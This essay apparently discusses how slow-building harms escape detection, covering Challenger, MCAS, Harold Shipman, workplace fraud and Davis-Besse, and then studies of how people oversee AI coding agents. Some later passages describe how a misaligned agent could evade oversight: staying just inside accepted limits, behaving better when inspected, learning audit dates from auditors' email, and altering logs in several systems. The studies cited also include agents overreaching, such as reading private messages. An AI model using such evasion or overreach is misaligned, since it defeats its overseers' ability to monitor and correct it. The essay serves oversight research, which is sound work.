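No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F requires extending a curve by 22 degrees. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published by the National Research Council in 1988, shows how much uncertainty this adds. For the highest leak-check pressure, the committee's fitted curve is

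ln(p/(1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the chance of erosion in each field joint and t is the temperature of the joint in degrees Fahrenheit. At 53°F this gives p ≈ 0.33, or about two of the six joints, which matches what happened in January 1985. At 31°F it gives p ≈ 0.95, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.

To destroy the shuttle, gas that eroded a primary O-ring would also have to get past it, erode the backup and make the backup fail. The committee used earlier flights to estimate the chances of the first two steps at about 29% each, but no backup had ever failed, so the chance of the third has to be assumed. If an eroded backup had a one-in-four chance of failing, the committee's interval for the chance of losing at least one joint is about 1% to 12%. If it had a one-in-two chance, the same formula gives about 2% to 22%.

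In 1985 Thiokol had also run a laboratory test, squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart to see whether the rubber would spring back and stay in contact. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. These results made it hard to believe that a seal would work as well at 31°F as at 75°F, though they didn't translate directly into a failure rate, because shuttles had flown safely at 75°F and gas pressure helps to push a real O-ring into place.

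A risk that might be 1% or 20% is a good reason to wait for a warmer afternoon, even without a precise number. But on the night before the launch, the lack of a number counted against the people who wanted to wait. NASA had little interest in producing such numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything," and describes the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis.

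### How Boeing's MCAS software gained authority

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. MCAS is a closer analogy to an AI agent than an O-ring is, because it was software that gained authority in steps.

Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. MCAS was supposed to compensate by moving the horizontal tail. Barkett and colleagues recount that the system began as a minor one for rare situations, that Boeing expanded its authority during development, and that each change was assessed as acceptable.

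According to the official inquiries, MCAS as originally designed could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only at a steep angle with unusually strong g-forces. After flight tests showed handling problems at lower speeds too, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, and dropped the g-force condition, which made no sense in slow flight. The final version relied on a single sensor for the angle and could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

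Each of these changes had an engineering reason, like the requests in the office agent's file. But together, dropping the g-force condition and raising the limit made the reliance on one angle sensor far more dangerous, even though the sensor hadn't changed. With the condition in place, one bad sensor would have been much less likely to trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and a movement of 0.6 degrees would have been easier to correct. Reviewers could have caught the problem by reassessing the whole system after each expansion.

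Independent oversight was also weak. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. According to the congressional investigation that Barkett and colleagues cite, the agency's managers overruled some of its engineers who raised concerns.

MCAS is only partly a case of normalization of deviance. Its authority grew before the aircraft carried any passengers, so people had no long series of harmless incidents to get used to. It is better evidence that approving changes one at a time can hide their combined danger than that people become complacent over time. It also shows that this danger can build up within a few years of development, before there is an operating record to learn from.

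### Other explanations of drift

Other researchers describe drift in ways that would call for different audits. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort pushes people toward the edge of safe operation, often without their knowing where the edge is. Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He described "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own work. When the units then have to rely on each other, they find that they are following different rules. Sidney Dekker, as Barkett and colleagues summarize him, emphasizes that under competitive pressure each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. An auditor could find Snook's kind of drift by comparing what people do with the rulebook. That would have worked less well at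 NASA, where people had mostly followed procedure and had signed documents showing it. To find Rasmussen's kind, the auditor would need to know where the edge is, which may be unclear until an accident happens.

### Hindsight

The *Challenger* accident looks easier to prevent in hindsight than it was at the time. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Rogers Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to fly to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff did not see the risk that way.

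We also know in hindsight which variable to look at. Before the accident, engineers could have blamed the putty, the leak check, the fit of the segments or their repeated use, as well as the cold. If they had tested ten possible causes, the chance that at least one would produce a pattern as strong as the one in the January 1986 record by luck is about 4%. For the weaker pattern in the early 1985 data, it is about 24%. The record was therefore strong evidence by January 1986, even after allowing for the number of possible causes, but a year earlier it was only a good reason to investigate further.

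However, the engineers suspected the cold before the accident. Thiokol had named temperature as a factor in February 1985 and tested O-rings at different temperatures that spring. The Commission's criticism is strongest here because NASA and Thiokol had a specific hypothesis and nearly a year to check it against their own flight records, but neither did.

### The missing organizations where nothing went wrong

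Because accident investigators start from accidents, they rarely study organizations that rightly accepted similar warning signs, or that drifted for a while and then corrected themselves. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that organizations accept 1,000 anomalies like burned O-rings, and that five of those anomalies eventually lead to disaster. Investigators find a history of ignored warnings in all five cases. If 200 of the harmless anomalies came with similar warnings, stopping work for every such warning would mean 205 stops to prevent five disasters. That might be worth it for a spacecraft, but it would be hard to justify for an office agent with a $500 payment limit.

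*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers the wider literature but doesn't solve this problem. The researchers searched four databases for papers that used the term or close variants. The 33 of 147 results that met their criteria came from industries such as aviation, healthcare, and oil and gas. The recurring themes were production pressure, organizational culture, the normalization of risk and a lack of bad consequences.

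The review by Sedlar and colleagues shows that researchers in many industries find the concept useful and describe it in similar ways. It doesn't show how common normalization is or how often it causes accidents. Because most of the papers were conceptual, Sedlar and colleagues did not assess their quality. Their search terms also led them mostly to work by people who already thought the concept applied. They call their framework preliminary. Barkett and colleagues go further, citing the review as consistent evidence that these dynamics exist in every sector examined.

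Sedlar and colleagues also describe an analysis of NASA's records, which found that staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies per mission in the years before each shuttle accident. The analysts think people had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. But engineers also fix problems as a vehicle matures, which would also reduce the number of reports. Karnofsky's chart of AI incidents has the same ambiguity.

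A fairer test would use anomalies whose outcomes the reviewers don't know. Researchers could take the files on the O-rings, the foam and a few dozen other problems NASA had accepted, remove the names and everything written after a certain date, and ask experienced engineers from another industry to rank the problems by danger. If the O-rings and the foam ranked near the top, NASA's staff had probably become used to risks that an outsider could see. If they ranked in the middle, the warnings were less clear than they look today.

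The O-rings also differ from a misaligned AI system in ways that affect oversight. A misaligned system might learn what its overseers accept and stay just within that limit, or behave better when it expects an inspection. A seal can't adjust its erosion to stay just below an accepted 0.090 inches, so NASA's record was more trustworthy in that respect than a record of an AI agent's behavior would be. But Thiokol expected some of the lasting fixes for the joint to take several years, whereas a company can revoke most of an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

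## Slow harms that records and audits caught, and how late

At NASA, the evidence about cold seals stayed in the files until after the accident. Other slow harms were discovered while they were still going on. Examples include a British doctor who killed patients for more than twenty years, employees who steal from their companies for a year or more, and acid that ate through the lid of an American nuclear reactor. All of these left records. The doctor and the thieves also hid what they were doing, so their cases are a better guide to a misaligned AI system than the NASA case is.

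### Harold Shipman's death certificates

A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, had killed 215 patients, mostly older women, and had probably killed another 45. Individually, the deaths weren't surprising. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an 81-year-old with a bad chest whom Shipman visited at home in January 1986. Her relatives found her dead on the sofa, and nobody concluded that he had killed her until 16 years later. The statistician David Spiegelhalter later told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) into the deaths of babies at an English hospital that people can miss "slowly accumulating changes" in data like these.

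Another local doctor eventually became worried about the number of deaths. The police investigated Shipman in March and April 1998 and closed the case. The Shipman Inquiry later devoted a whole report to that investigation. Shipman murdered eight people that March. In June he forged the will of one of his victims, which led to a proper investigation and his arrest three months later.

Yet the killings had left a record in death certificates. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice, counted the certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice, and compared the count with the number expected based on other local GPs. By 1998 the excess among patients over 64 had reached 175 women and 49 men. This total is almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry confirmed in 2002.

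Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a cumulative test, a close relative of CUSUM, to the deaths of Shipman's older patients. It would have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024), Spiegelhalter says this would have been after only around 40 deaths. (The woman who died in January 1986 was the 65th victim by Spiegelhalter and Best's count, so 40 may be too low. Either way, at least 150 of the killings came later.)

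A simple version of the test shows where a number like 40 comes from. To look for a doctor whose patients die at twice the expected rate, the monitor keeps the running total

O ln 2 − E

where O is the number of deaths so far and E is the number expected. One of the thresholds Spiegelhalter plots has an error rate of one in a million, which means waiting until the total reaches about 13.8. If the death rate really has doubled, the total grows by 0.39 for each expected death. It reaches the threshold after about 36 expected deaths and 72 actual ones, so the doctor has killed 36 people.

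Suppose a slower killer raises the death rate by only 50%. The same test would reach the threshold only after about 174 murders, or 64 if someone had tuned it to the smaller increase. A slower killer therefore kills more people before the alarm goes off, as with any monitor that tracks a rate.

### The other doctors the tests flagged

The 1985 date is a best case. Spiegelhalter and Best call it theoretical, because nobody had the data on GPs' death rates at the time. The statisticians also knew what they were looking for, so they could choose older patients who had died at home.

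*Following Shipman* (2003), by Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London, came closer to testing a real monitor. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reports that they linked the official death register for 1993–99 with patient lists from five health authorities, including Shipman's. This gave them annual patient deaths for 1,009 GPs. According to a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, their chart would have flagged Shipman around 18 months before anyone raised concerns. That is much less than 13 years, but it could still have saved many lives.

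The monitor would also have flagged other doctors. It flagged 33 GPs at a fairly sensitive threshold and 12 at a stricter one. Shipman was in both groups, but he wasn't the most extreme case in the data. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, so if the rest were similar, a national monitor would have flagged roughly 880 over seven years at the sensitive threshold and 320 at the strict one.

Five of the 11 other GPs above the strict threshold worked in West Sussex. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, report what happened when the local health service investigated them. Their patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate, after adjusting for age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the GPs with the most nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates.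 Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. (Spiegelhalter told the Thirlwall Inquiry that all 11 had set off the alarm before Shipman did. That can't be quite right, because one of the five crossed the threshold in 1999, after Shipman's arrest.)

In *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality flagged up*, Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues (2004) examined two flagged GPs in the West Midlands and also found a link with nursing homes.

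The innocent explanation was probably correct in West Sussex, but hard to confirm. In 39 of the 153 cases, neither reviewer would have been confident enough to sign the death certificate, mainly because the notes contained too little information. Billett and colleagues also point out that care in nursing homes can be poor, so attributing a high death rate to nursing homes isn't enough. They found the investigation slow and expensive, even though it covered only one year for each doctor.

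An overseer of AI agents would face similar work. An agent that opens far more files than others may be stealing data, or it may work for the legal department. An alarm based on file counts can't distinguish the two, so someone has to investigate.

Records also have to be kept for the right unit. In 2004 British patients began to register with a practice instead of an individual doctor. In the Imperial team's simulations of a GP who killed ten patients a year, seven years of monitoring caught the GP 82–97% of the time with records for individual doctors, but only 41–75% of the time with records for whole practices. A company has the same problem if several AI agents share one account.

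### Workplace fraud

Shipman is a single case. For slow harm in large numbers, the best source is probably the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys professional investigators every two years about people who steal from their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the longer ones cost more:

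| How long the fraud lasted | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The longest frauds did not have the lowest monthly losses, although we would expect them to if thieves avoided detection by stealing slowly. Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its duration range gives about $10,500 a month for frauds that lasted 7–12 months, about $8,000–10,000 for those that lasted one to four years, and more for longer frauds. This check is rough, partly because ACFE asked each investigator for the largest recent case, which leaves out many small, slow thefts.

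How long a theft goes undetected seems to depend more on the thief's position than on the pace of the theft. Ordinary employees took $6,300 a month for 8 months before they were caught, managers took $8,900 a month for 14 months, and owners and executives took $20,700 a month for 23 months. People with more authority presumably last longer because fewer colleagues can check or challenge them. For an AI agent, this suggests that the permission to approve other people's access may be more worrying than a long series of small gains.

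Some types of fraud do fit the idea that small steps are hard to see. False expense claims cost only $1,900 a month and lasted 18 months. Billing schemes, which include invoices from fake suppliers, cost $6,400 a month and lasted 14 months. The office agent could reach that monthly loss with about 13 payments of $499.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, automated monitoring 3% and external audit 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers or vendors. Yet 83% of the organizations had external auditors for their financial statements, and nearly half monitored data proactively. An external audit mainly checks whether the accounts are accurate overall, and a theft of $100,000 may be too small to affect that.

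The frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips and 18 for external audits. One possible reason is that monitoring catches the easy cases early and leaves the rest for people to find.

Organizations that carried out surprise audits had a median duration of 8 months, compared with 16 for those that didn't, and about half the losses. The organizations that did the audits may also have been better run in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the audits.

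All these figures describe frauds that somebody caught. ACFE included only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Suppose ten frauds begin at a company, which catches five of them after a year and never notices the others. The data would show a median duration of 12 months and omit the other five. The long-term trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. The median duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there. Faster detection would explain this, but so would a growing number of long frauds that nobody finds.

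### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, the lid of the reactor vessel is made of carbon steel more than six inches thick, and nozzles for the control rods pass through it. Cooling water containing boric acid leaked through cracks in a nozzle, and the acid corroded the steel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, workers repairing the nozzle cracks found a cavity "by chance" on March 5, 2002. It had a surface area of roughly 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way through the carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so.

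The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry had considered this danger nine years earlier. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry concluded that severe corrosion of the lid was unlikely, because someone would detect the leaks before they did much damage, and the NRC agreed. Their reasoning was a version of the argument that slow harm is easier to catch, and it depended on people recognizing a leak when they saw one.

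The leak probably began in the mid-1990s, and the plant shut down to refuel in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Workers found boric acid on the lid but didn't remove all of it. By 2000 some of the deposits were the color of rust. Boric acid also fouled the building's air coolers, and rust clogged the filters on its radiation monitors. But other parts above the lid had leaked before, so staff had a ready explanation for the acid. They cleaned the coolers and changed the filters more often, which solved the immediate problem each time.

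In 2001 inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant. The NRC asked the highest-risk plants to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for its spring refueling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and accepted a date in mid-February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS, calls the case a "near miss and missed opportunity" and criticizes the NRC for abandoning the order.

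This case supports both sides of the argument about pace. The slow corrosion left years of evidence and allowed time for another inspection, whereas a lid that failed within days would have given nobody a chance to find the problem. But the evidence appeared in pieces that people could explain or clean up, and they missed the problem at three refuelings in a row. The delay of a few weeks probably mattered less than those earlier failures, though the NRC could not have known that when it agreed to wait.

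On balance, the Davis-Besse case seems to support the view that slow harm is harder to notice. The extra time helped only because of cracks at a different plant and a lucky repair. If the liner had been a little weaker, the damage would have come to light in an accident inquiry.

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC says it also reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant and was satisfied in 2009 that the operator had fixed its organizational problems.

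### When a long record helped

Baker's analysis of Shipman worked because it compared him with other doctors. If it had compared each year with Shipman's own recent average, a steady rate of killing would have looked normal. At Davis-Besse, staff knew how often they usually changed a filter, but nobody had decided how many extra changes should trigger an investigation.

Imperfect records can still reveal a problem if the difference is large enough. Spiegelhalter also led the statistical work for an inquiry into children's heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol. The seven datasets on deaths all disagreed, but Bristol still stood out clearly from the other 11 centers.

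Somebody also has to be responsible for looking for patterns across cases. Until Baker's review, nobody was responsible for adding up Shipman's certificates. After the scandals, England set up such monitoring for hospitals. The healthcare regulator tracked at least 10,000 measures of mortality, and a team at Imperial College sent hospitals monthly alerts from 2007. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* describes the Imperial alerts as critical in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that was later the subject of a public inquiry. But the regulator paused its system at the start of the Covid pandemic and, as far as Spiegelhalter knew in January 2025, had not restarted it. The Imperial system had stopped too. Even monitoring that works can lapse, probably more easily after years without a scandal.

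Independent review matters because people are bad at judging their own units. Spiegelhalter argues that hospitals can't be left to decide when to act on a warning, since they are "capable of considerable self-deception". Organizations sometimes deceive others too. Davis-Besse's operator admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition and past inspections, and it paid $28 million. But independent reviewers won't help much if they are looking for something else, as the 2% figure for external auditors suggests.

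Finally, insiders need a way to report what they see. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a formal reporting channel, compared with 17 months at those without one. The Health Foundation, summarizing the Shipman Inquiry, blames the lack of earlier complaints on reverence for doctors and poor routes for reporting. But a route isn't enough on its own. The doctor who worried about Shipman in 1998 reached the authorities, but the police closed the investigation without making the kind of comparison Baker made three years later.

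### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nobody was monitoring GPs' death rates while Shipman was killing, so he had no reason to adapt to a monitor. Researchers who later tested such monitors assumed that the next murderer would know about them and move to a new practice to avoid building up a record, so they used only three years of data. With that limit, the best charts had a better-than-even chance of catching a GP who killed ten patients a year, but they didn't reliably catch one who killed five, and they raised many false alarms. An AI agent that manages the company calendar might know the date of the next audit, and even a surprise audit would help only if the agent couldn't find out about it beforehand, for example from the auditors' email.

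A capable agent may also be able to change the record, as human fraudsters often do. Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's data involved no concealment, while 28% involved altered electronic files and 17% involved deleted or withheld ones. But a bookkeeper who alters an invoice usually can't alter the bank's copy or the customer's memory. An agent with access to many systems might change several copies at once, and quickly. In the office, the auditors would want a copy of the logs from before week 76, stored somewhere the agent can't reach.

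Tips may be less useful with AI agents too. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign, most often living beyond their means. An AI agent doesn't spend stolen money on itself or become irritable when a colleague asks about an invoice. Customers and suppliers could still notice missing money or strange messages, but would be less likely to notice that an agent had gained a permission it didn't need.

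Comparing an agent with its peers could also fail. GPs practice separately, so one murderer among 1,009 stands out. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the same model, they may all have the same fault, and then none would stand out from the average. It would be better to compare them with a different model or with people doing the same work.

Some checks are easier to run on AI than on people, however. Banks have long made employees take vacations so that somebody else does their job and sees their files. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organizations with mandatory vacations or job rotation and 12 months at the others, yet only 27% of organizations had such a policy. People dislike being moved around, and training a replacement takes time. A company could hand its agent's work to a different system for a week every quarter and compare what the two did.

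## How users oversee AI agents as they grant more autonomy

Enough people now use AI agents for researchers to measure how users supervise them. Most of the data come from programmers who use agents to write code. The data show fairly clearly that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but it is much less clear whether they also catch fewer problems.

### What Anthropic measured

In February 2026, Anthropic released a study of agent autonomy based on millions of interactions between people and its Claude models. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from agents that other companies built on Claude, where the researchers could see only single actions. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the transcripts instead of reading them, so some of the results depend on the judgment of the same kind of model that people were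 supervising.

These are the main results for Claude Code:

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

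A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The last row shows the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users had doubled, or because people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

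The longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause and that users were also becoming more trusting and more ambitious. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is roughly what we would expect to see if the users' trust were justified, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

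### Whether users changed or careful users left

The first two rows of the table compare people with different amounts of experience rather than following the same users over time, so the rate of automatic approval can rise even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 80 never do, so the rate is 20%. If 50 of the 80 careful users stop using the agent before their 750th session and everyone else stays, the rate rises to 20 out of 50, or 40%.

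Differences between users probably explain part of the increase. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged at least about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. But some of them probably changed, because Claude Code required manual approval by default and people needed time to learn whether they liked it. Anthropic could separate the two effects by checking how users who reached 750 sessions had behaved in their first 50.

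The distinction affects what a company should do. Reminders and breaks might help people who have become careless, but they wouldn't help if the careful people had stopped using the agent and left the supervision to everyone else.

### Lapsing attention or a different way of supervising

These figures could mean that users' attention is lapsing. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of approval fatigue. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

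Users also grant lasting permissions. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without an approval prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets an agent run almost anything it can write in Python.

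In February, Anthropic favored the other reading, that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions both become more common. Users also seem to examine some decisions much more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, though they may sometimes reject a plan just because they would like a different one. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did part of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out a plan with it.

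We can't tell from the approval rate which reading is right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two reviewers each refuse seventy, for an approval rate of 93%. A careful reviewer refuses all ten dangerous requests and sixty harmless ones that she finds unnecessary. A careless reviewer refuses seventy at random and so, on average, stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones.

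The number of interruptions is also a weak measure of oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more help.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, shows that such counts can be a poor measure of safety. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, regardless of how much of the coding they left to the agent. But an automated scanner found that "vibe coding", in which people leave most of the coding to the agent, introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the 0.15 introduced when people and the agent worked on the code together.

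To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's bad actions people catch when it asks for permission, while it is working, and in a review afterwards.

### How many bad actions people catch

Anthropic has published a direct measurement of the first stage. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

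This is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous requests, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. The late group may have contained more hasty testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

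Anthropic used the experiment to argue for its own product, an automated reviewer called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the two reviewers' mistakes overlapped. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people catch only one dangerous command in seven at the prompt, a user who stops reading prompts and watches the agent's progress instead gives up fairly little. The experiment therefore gives some support to both readings, since attention at the prompt seems to lapse and moving it elsewhere may be a sensible response. The main exception is an action that nobody can undo, because noticing it afterwards doesn't help. Anthropic estimated in February that such actions make up 0.8% of the total, which still comes to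 about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million.

Prompts can also work much better than they did for these testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for about 11 minutes as it ran one day's errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these. They saw few prompts, and those were in plain language, whereas programmers often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that in 31 of them the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do to the user's files, so closer attention alone would not have helped much.

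Yan also found that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people oversee an assistant. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for four out of five rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Participants who decided on every action case by case approved 40%. The gap is about as large, at 61% and 32%, without one of the seven actions, a harmless call to the airport. Both groups reported feeling highly in control. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because the two groups did not see exactly the same prompts, but setting a rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the danger.

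There is less evidence about the second stage. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, mostly because they stopped it whenever it did something unexpected. But they narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, and several missed some of its actions because the screen changed too fast.

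For the third stage, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who reviewed an agent's work for defects that produced no error message. They kept running tests and inspecting the output but didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Code review can also miss actions such as running commands or opening files, which may leave no trace in the finished program (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

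These studies cover different people, tasks and stages, so we can't combine their results. None of them tracks how the share of bad actions that users catch changes over hundreds of sessions, so the rise in automatic approval could reflect either justified trust or weakening oversight.

### Correct answers from the wrong method

Reviewing results can fail even when the reviewers are experts looking for faults. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, who wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* for Data & Society, observed a biology laboratory that was testing how well agents could do its routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group.

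That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer on another batch of flies.

Passi and Singh also describe an error that people could miss even if they checked the intermediate results. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame of video. The program still runs without errors, and the chart looks plausible.

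Checking every step isn't realistic either. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher in the laboratory relied on a check that took seconds but required him to know how flies walk. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so he plotted the movement of both and looked at whether the lines alternated. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier.

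These are individual cases from one laboratory, so they show how such errors can go undetected but not how often. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and the remaining failures are harder to see. That would be a problem for slow expansion, since a company usually extends an agent's permissions after it has worked well for a long time.

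### How supervision may wear people down

Approval fatigue could pass after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who leave the work to an agent suffer a lasting loss of skill.

Probably the most striking evidence they cite comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before its introduction. The study compared two periods and was not a controlled experiment, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed. It also measured how well doctors do the work themselves, which is relevant to supervision only to the extent that a supervisor needs that skill to spot mistakes.

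In an older but better-controlled experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people complete a navigation task with the help of a computer system, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Keeping some control over the decisions reduced the problem. This is evidence that staying involved helps, but the experiment covered only a short session, so it can't show whether months of supervision cause lasting harm.

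Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, which found that doctors were less likely to act on computer reminders the more of them they received, especially if many were repeats. But doctors' response to a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time. If the same is true of permission prompts, a company could prevent much of the fatigue by showing fewer, more informative ones. Lost skills would be harder to restore, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI.

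Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines, because judging a search result is easier than authorizing one step of a plan while the agent is carrying it out, and because agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. They also worry about a feedback loop in which a model trained on tired users' approvals may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired users approve.

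Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes a similar decline in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but no longer do after weeks of false alarms. He offers no data, but his account fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

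Amazon sets firm limits on what each agent can do and holds the person who deployed it responsible for the results. That should make people think harder before they deploy an agent, but it won't help them notice a problem while the agent is running. Passi and Singh warn that users can be blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

### Letting an agent earn more autonomy

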